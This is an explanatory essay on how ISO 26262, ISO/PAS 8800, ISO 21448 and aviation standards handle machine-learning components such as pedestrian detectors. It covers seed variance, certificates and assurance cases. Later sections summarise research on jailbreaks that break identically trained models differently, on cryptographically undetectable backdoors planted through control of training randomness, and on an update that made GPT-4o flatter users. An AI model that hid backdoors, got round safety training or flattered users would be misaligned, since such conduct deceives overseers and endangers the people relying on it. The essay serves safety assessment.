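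The pedestrian detector lacks both a specification and readable internals. Salay and Czarnecki give no score for that combination, and readers can't calculate one from their report, which includes the standard's marks for only one sample table, on error handling. But a method that fails when one of the two is missing will also fail when both are, so the detector can score at most 0.26 for verification and 0.52 for testing. Its testing score is probably close to the limit, because unreadable internals alone lower that score by only 3%.

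The scores measure how much of the standard's advice a team can still follow, but nobody has shown how much each piece of advice contributes to safety. The scores may also make the methods that still apply look more useful than they are. For example, testing against requirements counts as usable, but it covers only the requirements that somebody has managed to write.

ISO 26262 and trained networks also conflict over test failures, which the scores do not reflect. The standard treats every failed software test as serious and requires the team to assess it carefully, because programmers can remove any error they know about. A trained network normally gets some test images wrong, as its developers expect, but the standard allows for a low failure rate only in hardware.

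### Stating the intent of a rule

Salay and colleagues suggested that the standard should state the purpose of each technique instead of its details. For example, the ban on reusing variable names exists to make code easier to understand. The standard could instead require "accepted clarity increasing" techniques and let developers choose ones that suit their programming style.

The suggestion works only if accepted techniques exist. Salay and Czarnecki reviewed the standard's design principles a year later and found no generally accepted equivalents for machine learning. If the standard had required clarity from a network, developers would have had no generally accepted way to achieve it.

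A substitute may also serve only part of the original requirement's purpose. Salay and Czarnecki proposed replacing the standard's measures of code coverage with measures of how many of a network's neurons the tests activate. Code coverage also exposes code that no requirement calls for, as Rushby pointed out for aircraft software. Neuron coverage can't do this because an active neuron doesn't correspond to any requirement.

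### Partial specifications

Since a complete specification of a pedestrian is out of reach, Salay and Czarnecki wanted the standard to require the strongest partial one that a team can find. Let F be a detector that takes an image I and answers yes or no. A necessary condition is one that must hold whenever the answer is yes:

F(I) = yes ⇒ I meets the necessary condition

Their example is that a pedestrian is less than 8 feet (about 2.4 metres) tall. A sufficient condition works in the other direction:

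I meets the sufficient condition ⇒ F(I) = yes

Here the example is an object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected and standing upright. People in wheelchairs don't fit this description, but anything that does fit it should count as a pedestrian. A third type of rule, called an invariant, names a change g to the image that must not change the answer:

F(g(I)) = F(I)

Examples of g are moving the picture one pixel to the right or adding snow to the scene.

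Developers can use rules like these to generate extra training images and to guide training. They can also try to prove that the trained network satisfies the rules, and conventional software in the car can reject outputs that violate them.

The height rule is easy to apply because software can calculate an object's height from its distance and the size of its box in the image. But the rule only rules out false alarms. Only a sufficient condition can require a detector to find pedestrians, because a detector that answers no to every image satisfies the height rule and every invariant while missing every pedestrian.

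Sufficient conditions, however, are hard for developers to check. Salay and Czarnecki wrote theirs in formal logic, with symbols for legs, arms, a torso and a head. They point out that to test an image against this condition, a program has to find the legs in a grid of pixels, and nobody can specify a leg any better than they can specify a pedestrian. They call this a grounding problem, after the symbol grounding problem in cognitive science, which is about how symbols become connected to the things they stand for.

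Their workaround is to describe the body as a jointed wire frame that a program can fit to the pixels. People can understand such a frame, and researchers had already used similar models to detect pedestrians. But developers have to train these models partly on examples, so part of the specification would be a trained model with its own errors. A shop-window mannequin also has two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, so even a perfect check of this condition would sometimes give the wrong answer.

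The invariants also need limits on how far an image may be changed. If the rule about moving the picture held for every image, a developer could apply it repeatedly until the pedestrian had left the picture, and the detector would still have to report a pedestrian. Similarly, enough added snow would hide the pedestrian completely. For snow, the limit depends on when a person is still recognisable, which again nobody can specify.

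### Specifying the data

The other half of the proposed requirement is a specification for the training and test data. It would list the scene features that matter, such as weather or time of day, divide each into ranges, and state how well the data must cover the combinations. The data would have to include dangerous situations more often than they occur on the road, so that the network makes fewer errors in them. A reviewer could then check the collected images against the specification.

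A team can write a specification of the training data, unlike one of pedestrians, and it restores something like the left side of the V. But its coverage is limited, because ten features with five values each already give nearly ten million combinations, and the list includes only the features that somebody thought of. Salay and colleagues doubted that more or better training data alone could ever lower the error rate enough for a high ASIL. The specification also describes only the training data, so meeting it doesn't show that the trained network behaves correctly on those scenes.

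### Allowing machine learning only where programming fails

Salay and Czarnecki also proposed a check at the start of development. For each safety requirement, the team must assess whether ordinary programming could meet it acceptably and, if so, use programming.

They illustrate the gate with two requirements. "Detect all pedestrians within 10 meters" needs machine learning because of the word "pedestrians". They think lidar (which measures distance with laser light), radar and conventional signal processing can handle "Detect obstacles within 10 meters" without it. Since all pedestrians are obstacles, a car that only has to avoid hitting things could rely on the second requirement for safety and use the network for comfort and efficiency. It would still need the network if it had to choose which of two obstacles to hit.

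The gate is probably the most useful of these proposals, because it reduces the number of safety requirements that depend on a network. But the obstacle example is less clear-cut, because "an object worth braking for" is also hard to specify. Spanfelner and colleagues described radar systems that can mistake a drink can or a drain cover for a car and trigger an emergency brake, so the software has to decide which reflections matter. A car that braked for everything would meet the stricter requirement but cause rear-end collisions. Salay and Czarnecki themselves note that a car benefits from knowing which objects are people, because people move less predictably than other objects.

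A related rule would require teams to choose the most readable type of model that can do the job. This can help in chassis control. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Chassis Control Functions*, by Burton, Kurzidem and colleagues, describes a project by the research institute Fraunhofer IKS and Porsche in which the explainability of the chosen technique supported the safety argument, although the project still deviated from earlier approaches based on ISO 26262. The rule leaves little choice for recognising pedestrians in camera images, because the types of model that work well are mostly neural networks.

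### What Swedish engineers made of it

For *Safely Entering the Deep*, Borg, Englund and colleagues (2019) held six workshops with engineers from Swedish industry, including Volvo's car and truck makers. Their running example was a camera that detects animals on the road. The participants could not agree on how to interpret ISO 26262 for such a system. They did not know whether a network counts as a single software unit or a larger component, what complete test coverage means for it, or which measure of accuracy belongs in its requirements. They also wondered whether training images taken from a car would also work for a truck, whose camera sits much higher.

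One of their questions was whether the standard's targets for hardware failures could apply to a network's mistakes, which is close to what Spanfelner and colleagues had proposed. Si, Krini and colleagues, in *Approach to Define the Reliability of Safety-Related Machine Learning Based Functions*, tried to work out such a measure for pedestrian detection in 2021. They took a detector with a score of 90.2%, treated this as its chance of being right on one video frame, and required it to find the person in at least two of three frames. If the frames are independent, the chance of success rises to

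3 × 0.902² × 0.098 + 0.902³ ≈ 0.973

But successive frames show almost the same scene. If the detector misses a person in dark clothes in one frame, it is likely to miss them in the next, so the real improvement will be smaller than if the misses were independent. Butler and Finelli warned against assuming independence between versions of one program written by different teams. Random hardware faults in separate parts are much closer to independent, which is one reason the hardware targets don't transfer easily.

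Borg and colleagues also surveyed 49 practitioners from safety-critical fields in the summer of 2017, including 20 from the car industry and 14 from aerospace. Twenty-nine expected machine learning to be important in their organisation's safety-critical products, but only ten thought their organisation was well prepared for it. Although many of the respondents worked under process standards, they expected more from testing the product. They considered simulated test cases the most promising solution and ranked process guidelines second to last, just ahead of probabilistic methods. The researchers recruited respondents through their own contacts and LinkedIn, and none claimed to be an expert in machine learning, so the ranking shows only what one group of engineers thought at the time.

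The researchers concluded that small updates to ISO 26262 would not close the gap, so new standards were probably needed. They also recommended a "safety cage", a conventional program that monitors the network's input and takes over when a scene differs too much from the training data.

### One network for the whole drive

The proposed repairs assume that the network is one component among many, with a task engineers can name. In 2016 researchers at the chip company Nvidia trained a network that turned camera images directly into steering commands, with no separate lane detector or route planner. Salay and colleagues advised that ISO 26262 should not allow this approach, which is called end-to-end learning.

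Their main reason is that the standard relies on dividing a system into small parts with clear functions, so that assessors can understand each part and then how the parts fit together. An end-to-end network has no such parts. Researchers might find groups of neurons that seem to detect lanes or plan a path, but retraining the network on slightly different data could rearrange them, and the assessors would have to start over. Salay and colleagues also cited research showing that end-to-end training sometimes requires exponentially more data.

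Si and colleagues limited their reliability measure to systems with separate stages for a similar reason. A team can count how often a pedestrian detector misses people, but safety requirements for an end-to-end system are more abstract and much harder to turn into measurements. They also report Nvidia's counterargument that hand-designed interfaces limit performance by restricting the information passed between stages.

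These objections concern how easily people can assess an end-to-end system, and they don't show that such a system drives worse. If Nvidia is right about the lost information, the design that is easier to certify could be more dangerous on the road. Separate stages let engineers find out which stage failed and put a conventional check between two of them, but the pedestrian detector is one of those stages and still has no specification.

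Some companies adopted end-to-end networks anyway. In early 2024 Tesla began giving customers driver assistance software in which a single network handled city streets, replacing more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code. In 2025 it started a robotaxi service using the same approach. The system that Nvidia presented with Mercedes-Benz in January 2026 uses an end-to-end network to drive and conventional software, running in parallel, to enforce safety limits. Engineers can apply the existing software rules to the conventional part, but the network remains as hard to assess as Salay and colleagues feared.

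### The third edition

The 2018 edition is still in force. ISO confirmed it in 2024 and now lists its software part for revision. The draft of ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, has an annex that, like the audit by Salay and colleagues, identifies gaps in ISO 26262 for machine learning. The annex also adapts the software part of ISO 26262 to machine learning.

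The third edition of ISO 26262 should bring some of this into the main standard. *What to expect with version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), a blog post from the American testing company UL, reported a plan to tailor the software part to machine learning. Work on that part began in October 2024, according to *Road vehicles*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. *Evolution of Functional Safety* (2024), a presentation by the British vehicle engineering company HORIBA MIRA, gave the end of 2027 as the likely publication date. By July 2026, the timetable in *Automotive Standards Update* (2026), from Omnex, a consultancy that trains companies in these standards, had moved to the second quarter of 2028. Omnex still listed the validation of machine learning, including training data, among the gaps the committees had to address.

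## What a training process settles about the trained model, and what it leaves open

A future edition of ISO 26262 could prescribe how carmakers gather data, train a network and document the work. Certifying a network under those rules would mean assuming that the same careful training produces an equally good network every time. Developers can test this assumption by running the same training program several times and comparing the networks, much as factory inspectors check a manufacturing process by sampling parts.

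Runs of the same training process differ because training uses random numbers. The program picks the initial weights at random and shuffles the examples. Each step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so a different start or order changes the steps that follow. Developers control the initial weights and the order through the seed, a number that determines all the random numbers that follow.

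The path wouldn't matter if every path ended at the same weights, but many sets of weights can fit the same examples. Imagine a toy pedestrian detector with two inputs:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Here x₁ is 1 if the image contains an upright figure, and x₂ is 1 if there is a shadow on the road. Otherwise they are 0. The developers took all their pictures in sunshine, so figure and shadow always appear together. The score should be 1 when both are present, and any two weights that add up to 1 achieve this. Since x₁ and x₂ are always equal, training changes both weights by the same amount at every step. If they start at 0.1 and 0.3, they end at 0.4 and 0.6. If they start at 0.5 and −0.1, they end at 0.8 and 0.2. Both detectors score every sunny picture correctly. On an overcast day the figure has no shadow, so the first detector gives a score of 0.4 and the second 0.8. If the car brakes for scores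 above 0.5, only the second detector makes it brake.

Real networks have far more freedom of this kind. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of identical networks on the same examples in the same order, with all other randomness removed. Slightly changing a single weight in one copy early in training made the two end at different solutions, but the same change later did not. Networks with different weights can still compute the same outputs, as when two units in a layer are swapped along with their connections, so a difference in weights matters for safety only if the networks also behave differently.

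### Fifty networks from one pipeline

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on the usual test, which uses examples held back from the same collection as the training data. They trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed, and tested them on both the original test photographs and distorted versions.

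| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between copies |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

The copies were almost equally accurate on the original photographs, but their accuracy varied about 20 times as much on pixelated ones. A copy's accuracy on the original photographs barely predicted its accuracy on the distorted ones. A larger model, which other researchers had first trained on 300 million images, was more accurate and varied less on pixelated images, but its copies still differed by 1.9 points when the contrast changed.

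The 50 copies failed in different ways, although their process records would be identical except for the seed. A reviewer with perfect records therefore could not have picked out the copies that handle pixelated images well. Developers usually blame such failures on training data that doesn't match the conditions of use. That can't be the whole explanation here, because it should have made all 50 copies fail in the same way, so better data alone may not be the remedy.

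D'Amour and colleagues found similar problems in medical models. They trained ten copies of a network that detects eye disease in photographs of the retina, and the copies differed more in accuracy on pictures from a type of camera missing from the training data. The evidence was weaker for a network that classifies skin conditions. Accuracy varied more between copies on some skin types, but only one type showed clearly more variation than small samples would explain, and the researchers called that analysis exploratory.

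### What stays the same between runs

Average accuracy under familiar conditions is much more stable. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained a small image classifier 60,000 times. The best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart, but most of that gap was luck with the particular test images. When Jordan split the test images in half, the top quarter of runs on one half did only 0.02 points better than average on the other. Accuracy varied more between runs when training was unstable or when conditions differed from the training data, which fits the results for distorted photographs.

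Recent models show the same stability. In *Order Matters* (2026), researchers trained four object detectors, which can find pedestrians in images, with three seeds each. The detectors scored around 50, with standard deviations of only 0.06 to 0.15 points. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), a language model with 3 billion weights had average scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 with three different seeds, although its results on one grammar test varied by 1.6 points.

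A check of three training runs can easily miss a rare bad one. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 language models, ten at each of five sizes, and found two outliers. Those were also the only two runs in which the loss jumped suddenly during training, so an assessor could have identified them from the training log, which is process evidence.

Two training runs with the same average score can still produce models that make different mistakes. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between the answers of models of the same size and found a score of only about 0.5, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A certified training process might therefore determine roughly how many pedestrians a detector misses in familiar conditions, but not which ones.

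Provable properties can also vary between networks from the same training pipeline. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten networks to read handwritten digits, all about 99.5% accurate. For each of 100 images, a program tried to prove that no small change to the pixels could alter the network's answer. At one size of change, it succeeded for 54% of the images on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points between networks. Some failures may be due to the program's limit of five minutes per image. Still, a proof about one of these networks would be poor evidence about the next one from the same pipeline.

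### The same data, different weaknesses

Safety training teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests, but some users reword their requests to get around it. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) asked whether two models with the same training have the same weak spots. For each of 25 collections of training data, they took three models of about a billion weights that differed only in the seed. They gave two copies of each model the same safety training, which made 150 models, and recorded how often each one answered some 3,200 reworded requests.

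Two models that came from the same initial training run had almost the same weak spots, with a correlation of 0.984. The correlation was 0.811 for models from separate runs on the same data, and 0.779 when the data also differed. The overall rate of harmful answers depended more on the data, which accounted for about half of the variation between models, though with a wide margin of error. Records of the training data therefore give some indication of how often a model fails, but much less of where it fails.

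Repeating a training run with the same seed may not reproduce the same model. Chang and colleagues repeated one run twice with its original seed, data and code, and the new models resembled the original only slightly more than models from other seeds did (0.844 against 0.814). Graphics chips don't always perform calculations in the same order, which causes tiny rounding differences that can grow if they occur early in training. A developer who loses the file of weights may therefore be unable to recreate the model from its training records.

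Larger models may vary less between training runs. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that the predictions of larger models drew closer together late in training, while those of smaller models never did. Predictions of rare words varied most. But the experiment on reworded requests gave similar results at 150 million, 300 million and a billion weights. Commercial models are far larger, and few laboratories can afford to train one several times just to measure the variation.

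### Which model a certificate covers

A certificate for a network's behaviour has to specify the exact file of weights it covers. An assessor can identify the file by its cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the contents that changes if any weight changes. The certificate must also cover the surrounding software and the operating conditions, since the same weights can perform well in sunshine but badly in fog.

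Developers of small networks could instead train 20 copies of a pedestrian detector, test them all in rain, fog and darkness, and certify the range of results. The factory inspector's reasoning would then apply again, because the sample would be evidence about the next copy. Even a few runs help. When Chang and colleagues compared two collections of data by training one model on each, they ranked the collections in the wrong order 23% of the time. Using three training runs per collection reduced the typical error in a collection's score from 3.4 to 2.0 points. But a range of results describes the process, and the copy in the car could still be the worst of the 20.

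Retraining produces a new file, so the old certificate no longer applies to the model in use. Salay and colleagues warned that retraining could rearrange the internals of an end-to-end driving network. An assessor therefore has to decide how much of the assessment to repeat after a small change.

### How much small changes matter

Developers often adapt a finished model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two language models on harmless questions and answers, then sent the models 440 unsafe requests. The fine-tuned models complied more often than the originals in every combination of model and data. In the most extreme case, the same data and settings produced a model that complied with 73% of the requests or one that complied with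 82%, depending on the random seed. Some of that gap comes from randomness in the answers, but a developer who fine-tuned only once would not know whether they had the more compliant model or the less compliant one.

Other harm from fine-tuning is less predictable. Earlier researchers had found that training a model to write insecure code could make it misbehave on unrelated subjects. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that this happened consistently across seeds in only 2 of 12 open models. The misbehaviour appeared after the models had largely learned the task, and stopping earlier prevented it while keeping 93% of the task performance on average. The stopping point is therefore worth recording, but an assessor would still have to test the model in question, because most of the models didn't react this way consistently.

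New versions also lose abilities that old ones had. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared successive releases of open language models. On one set of programming problems, the older versions solved between 43 and 125, and each new version failed 10 to 17 of the problems its predecessor had solved, or at least 8% of them. These were full new releases, so smaller changes may cause fewer failures.

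Developers can also underestimate the effects of a change. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that the company had expected to be fairly subtle. The update made the model flatter users, reinforce their negative emotions and encourage impulsive actions. Several changes had each looked beneficial when OpenAI checked them separately, but the company believes that combining them may have caused the problem. The update did well on standard tests, and trial users liked it. A few expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but no test before release measured flattery. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after completing the release.

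Kwok and colleagues found that networks with extensive earlier training were orders of magnitude more stable under small disturbances than freshly initialised ones. Two fine-tuned copies of one model can therefore be very similar, as the 0.984 correlation between models from the same initial run also suggests. But both copies may differ from the model the assessor approved, so somebody has to test the new weights even where a regulator approves planned updates in advance.

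### What only the records can show

Some facts about a model, such as where its training data came from, are very hard to recover from the finished file. Chang and colleagues used models' weak spots to identify which of 75 initial training runs each came from, and were right every time, but they needed another model from the same run for comparison. When they tried to identify the dataset, they were right for only 24 of 50 models. No test of a detector would show whether its developers had permission to use the pictures it was trained on.

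Testers can also use records of the training data to decide what to test. D'Amour and colleagues could test the eye-disease network on an unfamiliar camera only because they knew which cameras had taken the training pictures. They also cite a skin cancer classifier that relied heavily on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. Test pictures from the same clinics would contain the same kind of marks, so the classifier could score well by detecting the ink. An assessor who knew that doctors had already examined the patients in the training pictures could ask for a test on unmarked skin.

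Records of the training process can also show whether the test data stayed separate from the training data. A network trained on the test images may have memorised the answers, and no one can tell from its score alone. Chang and colleagues found that some of their public test prompts also appeared in the safety training data, and removed them. They could check because the safety training data was public. When a company keeps its training data secret, outsiders depend on its records.

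Test data also loses its independence when a developer uses it to choose among trained networks, even if none of them trained on it. In Jordan's experiment, the average run scored 94.4%, and runs with some random seeds scored above 95%. A developer who trained many copies and reported only the best could claim a tenth fewer errors without having a better network. To detect this, an assessor needs to know how many copies the developer trained and how the developer chose among them.

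### Tampering that no inspection can find

A dishonest developer could also plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only someone with a secret key can trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) studies backdoors that let the key holder change a classifier's answer by altering the input very slightly. In its example, a bank hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company could later sell applicants small changes to their details that guarantee approval.

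Their first theorem applies to any classifier and to an examiner who can only submit inputs and look at the outputs. If secure digital signatures exist, a standard assumption in cryptography, the developer can hide a backdoor so well that no efficient examiner will find an input on which the tampered model differs from the honest one. "Efficient" excludes methods whose running time becomes impractical as the problem gets larger. Ordinary accuracy tests therefore cannot expose the backdoor.

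In the second theorem, the examiner also has the weights and the training data, but still has no efficient way to tell the tampered model from an honestly trained one, provided that certain well-studied mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. This proof covers only two simple types of model, one of which is a network with a single hidden layer. Whether a backdoor can be hidden this well in the deep networks that detect pedestrians remains an open question. Tools that inspect a network's internals may also find less carefully hidden backdoors.

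In the second theorem, the dishonest developer uses the agreed data and training program and controls only the random numbers. Complete and accurate records of the data and code would therefore not reveal the tampering. As a remedy, Goldwasser and colleagues suggest a mathematical proof that the developer ran the agreed program correctly, using random numbers that the developer could not choose. Producing such a proof takes much more computation than the training. The proof also helps only if the customer already knows which training program to ask for, and many customers hire a developer because they don't know.

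Someone who can tamper only with the labels in the training data has less power than someone who controls the training run. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that a defender who has the weights and as many labelled examples of the trigger as the attacker used can work out the rule that sets off a backdoor planted through labels alone. The defender has to obtain those examples first, so the theorem does not help an assessor who doesn't know whether a backdoor exists. But it does make control of the training run more important than control of the labels alone. A dishonest developer can falsify the logs, so records of who controlled the run are worth little unless someone independent keeps or checks them.

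The following table applies these findings to the pedestrian detector.

| Claim | Can process records support it? | What an assessor needs |
|---|---|---|
| The training pictures came from the listed cameras and places | Yes | Records of data collection |
| The test pictures stayed out of training and model selection | Yes | Data logs and a list of all training runs |
| Nobody tampered with the training run | Yes, if someone independent checks them | Evidence of who controlled the data, code and random numbers |
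| This detector works in fog that was missing from the training data | No | Tests of these weights in fog |
| The detector is still as safe after fine-tuning | No | New tests of the new weights |
| The measured accuracy applies to the detector in the car | Only together with tests | Test results, proof of separate test data and a matching file hash |
| The next training run will give similar accuracy in familiar conditions | Only together with tests | Tests of several copies and records showing that the process stayed the same |

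## Process standards rewritten for machine learning

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers harm that a car causes while everything in it works as designed. It addresses functional insufficiencies, which are limits in what a system can do. A pedestrian detector can overlook someone in dark clothes without having a broken part or a bug in its code, so the danger falls outside ISO 26262's definition of a hazard. Under ISO 21448, the missed detection results from an insufficiency, and the dark clothes are the triggering condition that exposed it.

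Developers who follow ISO 21448 sort driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether the car handles them safely. They deal with known dangerous scenarios by improving the design or narrowing the operating conditions. They also have to use road tests and simulation to look for dangerous scenarios that nobody has thought of, until they can argue that few enough remain. They can analyze known scenarios on paper, but they need a working system to search for unknown ones.

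ISO 21448 applies only where safety depends on sensors and software that interpret the car's surroundings, as in emergency braking or automated driving. It does not cover an engine controller that uses AI to improve its performance, an example ISO itself gives. The standard also contains little on machine learning, so ISO followed it with a document on AI in cars.

### ISO/PAS 8800

ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI in mass-produced road vehicles other than mopeds, in December 2024. It adapts ISO 26262 to address malfunctions and extends ISO 21448 to address insufficiencies. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can issue faster than a full standard, and ISO already lists it as due for revision.

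The standard sets no detailed requirements for either the process or the product because, according to its introduction, the uses of AI vary too much and the technology changes too quickly. Each project must instead write its own assurance case, an argument that the AI is safe enough, and collect evidence for it at every stage, from the first requirements through the car's use on the road.

BSI, the British standards body, published a worked example, *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025). It covers a network that finds road signs in camera images for a self-driving vehicle, and concentrates on stop signs.

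### From missed stop signs to a score

The team first defines the inputs, including operating conditions and technical details such as image size. It then analyses the whole vehicle under the two older standards and decides how many stop signs the vehicle may miss per 1,000 miles. Because the camera captures each sign in many frames and the vehicle needs room to stop, the team converts this limit into requirements for single frames. The network must detect a stop sign on the vehicle's path in 95% of the frames with one within 80 metres. It must place the sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. When there is no stop sign, it apparently must report none in more than 99% of frames, though the wording is ambiguous.

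Hawkins does not give the permitted number of misses per 1,000 miles or explain how 95% was calculated from it. The limit on false alarms is also looser than it sounds. At 30 frames a second, a 1% error rate produces a false stop sign about every three seconds, which the vehicle's other software has to filter out by comparing frames and consulting other sensors.

Next, the team combines the three requirements into one score that developers commonly use for object detectors, the mean average precision. A detector attaches a confidence score to each box it draws. Raising the cut-off makes more of its reports correct (higher precision) but leaves more real signs unreported (lower recall). Average precision is the precision averaged over all levels of recall from 0 to 1, and the "mean" is taken over the types of sign. A box counts as correct only if it overlaps the true box well enough:

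overlap = area inside both boxes / area inside at least one box

The network must score at least 0.90 across listed levels of rain, fog, glare, daylight, damage to the sign and obstruction of the view.

A detector can pass on a single score and still fail one of the original requirements. Suppose it finds 90% of the stop signs without any false alarms and never finds the other 10%, whatever the cut-off. Its average precision is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0, or 0.90, so it passes. But if the test images show signs within 80 metres, it falls short of the required 95%. Hawkins says the team must justify the threshold against all three requirements, but describes such a check only for the sign's position.

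### Data, design and testing

The data requirements follow from the network's requirements. The images must resemble those from the vehicle's own camera and show signs used on British roads. Each box must enclose the whole sign, even when part of it is hidden. Every type of sign must appear equally often, and the data must include every viable combination of the listed conditions.

The example uses about 52,000 images, taken in Germany, of 43 types of sign. The team removes signs that Britain doesn't use, but this doesn't add British signs that Germany lacks. Warnings about particular wild animals are rare, so the team merges them into one type. The dataset has too few pictures of heavy rain, so the team makes more with generative AI and checks a random sample of them.

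The last data requirement is the hardest to meet. Four levels each of rain, fog and glare and three each of daylight, damage and obstruction make 4³ × 3³, or 1,728 combinations. Some are impossible in practice, but if all counted, 52,000 images would average about 30 per combination, and fewer than one per sign type in each combination.

In the design stage, ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to justify their choice of technology and to examine how the vehicle's computer differs from the one used for development. Hawkins's team starts from a network previously used in an autonomous truck and trains many candidates from it. The team tests them on the one-fifth of the images it had set aside, picks the one with the best balance between missed signs and false alarms, and records its reasons in a log.

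The images used to choose the network are no longer independent, so people outside the development team assemble a separate set for the final test. They add difficult cases, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and poor light. The chosen network keeps its score of 0.90 until artificial haze reaches 0.5 on the test's scale.

The stated aim was for the network to spot stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent driver. A haze of 0.5 doesn't show that unless someone also measures how well drivers do in the same haze and works out what real fog it corresponds to. If the result isn't good enough, Hawkins suggests the team could go back and restrict the vehicle to lighter fog.

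Hawkins's example ends before the vehicle goes on the road, but ISO/PAS 8800 also covers vehicles in use. The manufacturer has to plan how it will collect data from them, assess new risks and periodically re-examine the assurance case. The document also addresses retraining and the new validation and approval that follow it.

### Guidance for other industries

Makers of industrial machines or trains can't use a document written for cars. Their closest equivalent is ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report that covers three uses of AI: inside a safety function, in equipment that a conventional safety function keeps safe, and as a tool for designing safety functions.

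TR 5469 also sorts AI technologies into three classes. Class I technologies can meet the existing safety standards. Class II technologies can't fully meet them, but developers can find other methods to compensate. For Class III technologies, nobody knows a set of methods that would be sufficient to make them safe. The classes help a company decide whether to attempt a project, but a technical report contains no requirements, so nobody can certify a product against it.

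ISO and IEC are developing a successor, TS 22440, in several parts. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes the second part as guidance on risk factors, methods and architectures for the same kinds of use. According to BSI, the series covers all types of AI, with specific details on machine learning. The third part, which contains examples, is still at an early stage. Voting on a committee draft closed on 11 April 2026, according to the project entry for that part of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*.

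### Aviation's W

In 2019, EUROCAE, which writes European standards for aviation equipment, and the American engineering association SAE International set up a joint committee on AI. Its main project is a standard called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States.

The committee faced the same lack of specifications and readable internals as the car industry, and it also had a problem with DO-178C's measure of test coverage. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test can reach 100% coverage of a neural network, because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree. Full coverage is therefore almost no indication of how well someone has tested the network.

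The draft keeps DO-178C for the conventional software and adds a second V for the learning, turning the V-model into a W. In the first V, engineers write requirements for the "machine learning constituent", meaning the model plus the software that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs. They then gather and check the data, train the model, and verify it against the requirements. In the second V, they convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer, check that it still performs as well as it did after training, and test it as part of the aircraft.

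The first edition of ARP6983 / ED-324 will cover only networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. It will also exclude software at the two highest levels, A and B. The first SAE ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee hoped to publish in June 2026, according to its slides (SAE International & EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025). In late October 2026, the committee's page (EUROCAE, *WG-114*) still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026.

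The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has issued its own guidance in a series of concept papers, which also use the W. For safety-related AI, it expects carefully documented data, explanations suited to engineers and pilots, and performance tests on independent data. It also expects "generalisation bounds", which are limits on how much worse a model may do on new inputs than on its training data. At first, EASA will not accept machine learning in components at Level A or B.

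The second concept paper dates from March 2024. EASA (2026) proposed a third in June 2026, adding systems that learn by trial and error and operations with no human present. It took comments on the proposed paper until 12 August. The concept papers are not law. EASA published a formal proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI on 10 November 2025, according to a paper it prepared for a September conference of aviation authorities (EASA, 2026). *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that comments on the formal proposal had closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded to them. A second proposal will apply the general rules to separate areas of aviation.

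### Records or measurements

All these documents still describe a process, but each one except TR 5469 also contains requirements that no record of that process can meet. The table sorts the main ones and omits TR 5469, which contains no requirements.

| Document | Demands that records of work can meet | Demands that only measurements on the trained model can meet |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Analysis of insufficiencies and triggering conditions; a plan for the search for unknown dangers | Results showing how the finished system copes with known and unfamiliar scenarios |
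| ISO/PAS 8800 | The source of each requirement; data collection and checks; reasons for design choices; a plan for monitoring | Test results for the model alone and in the car; known weak spots; performance on the road |
| ED-324 (draft) | Checked requirements; data management; control of the development process | Verification of the trained model; proof that the aircraft's version performs as well |
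| EASA's concept papers | Data quality and labelling; a traceable history of each model version | Performance on independent data; generalisation bounds; stability when inputs change slightly |

The data requirements also involve measurements, such as a count of the foggy pictures, but they are in the records column because these measurements are of the data and not the network.

ISO 26262 also requires tests of the finished software, so the right-hand column is not entirely new, but the meaning of a test result has changed. Unlike conventional software, Hawkins's network may fail on 5% of the frames with a stop sign and still pass, so whether it passes depends on an error rate measured on one particular set of weights. The records mostly show whether to trust that measurement.

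The FAA thinks ED-324 still puts too much emphasis on the development process and too little on evaluating the artifact, as Bezzecchi and colleagues report. It has instead described six characteristics for which applicants should set requirements:

- how closely the model's outputs match the expected ones
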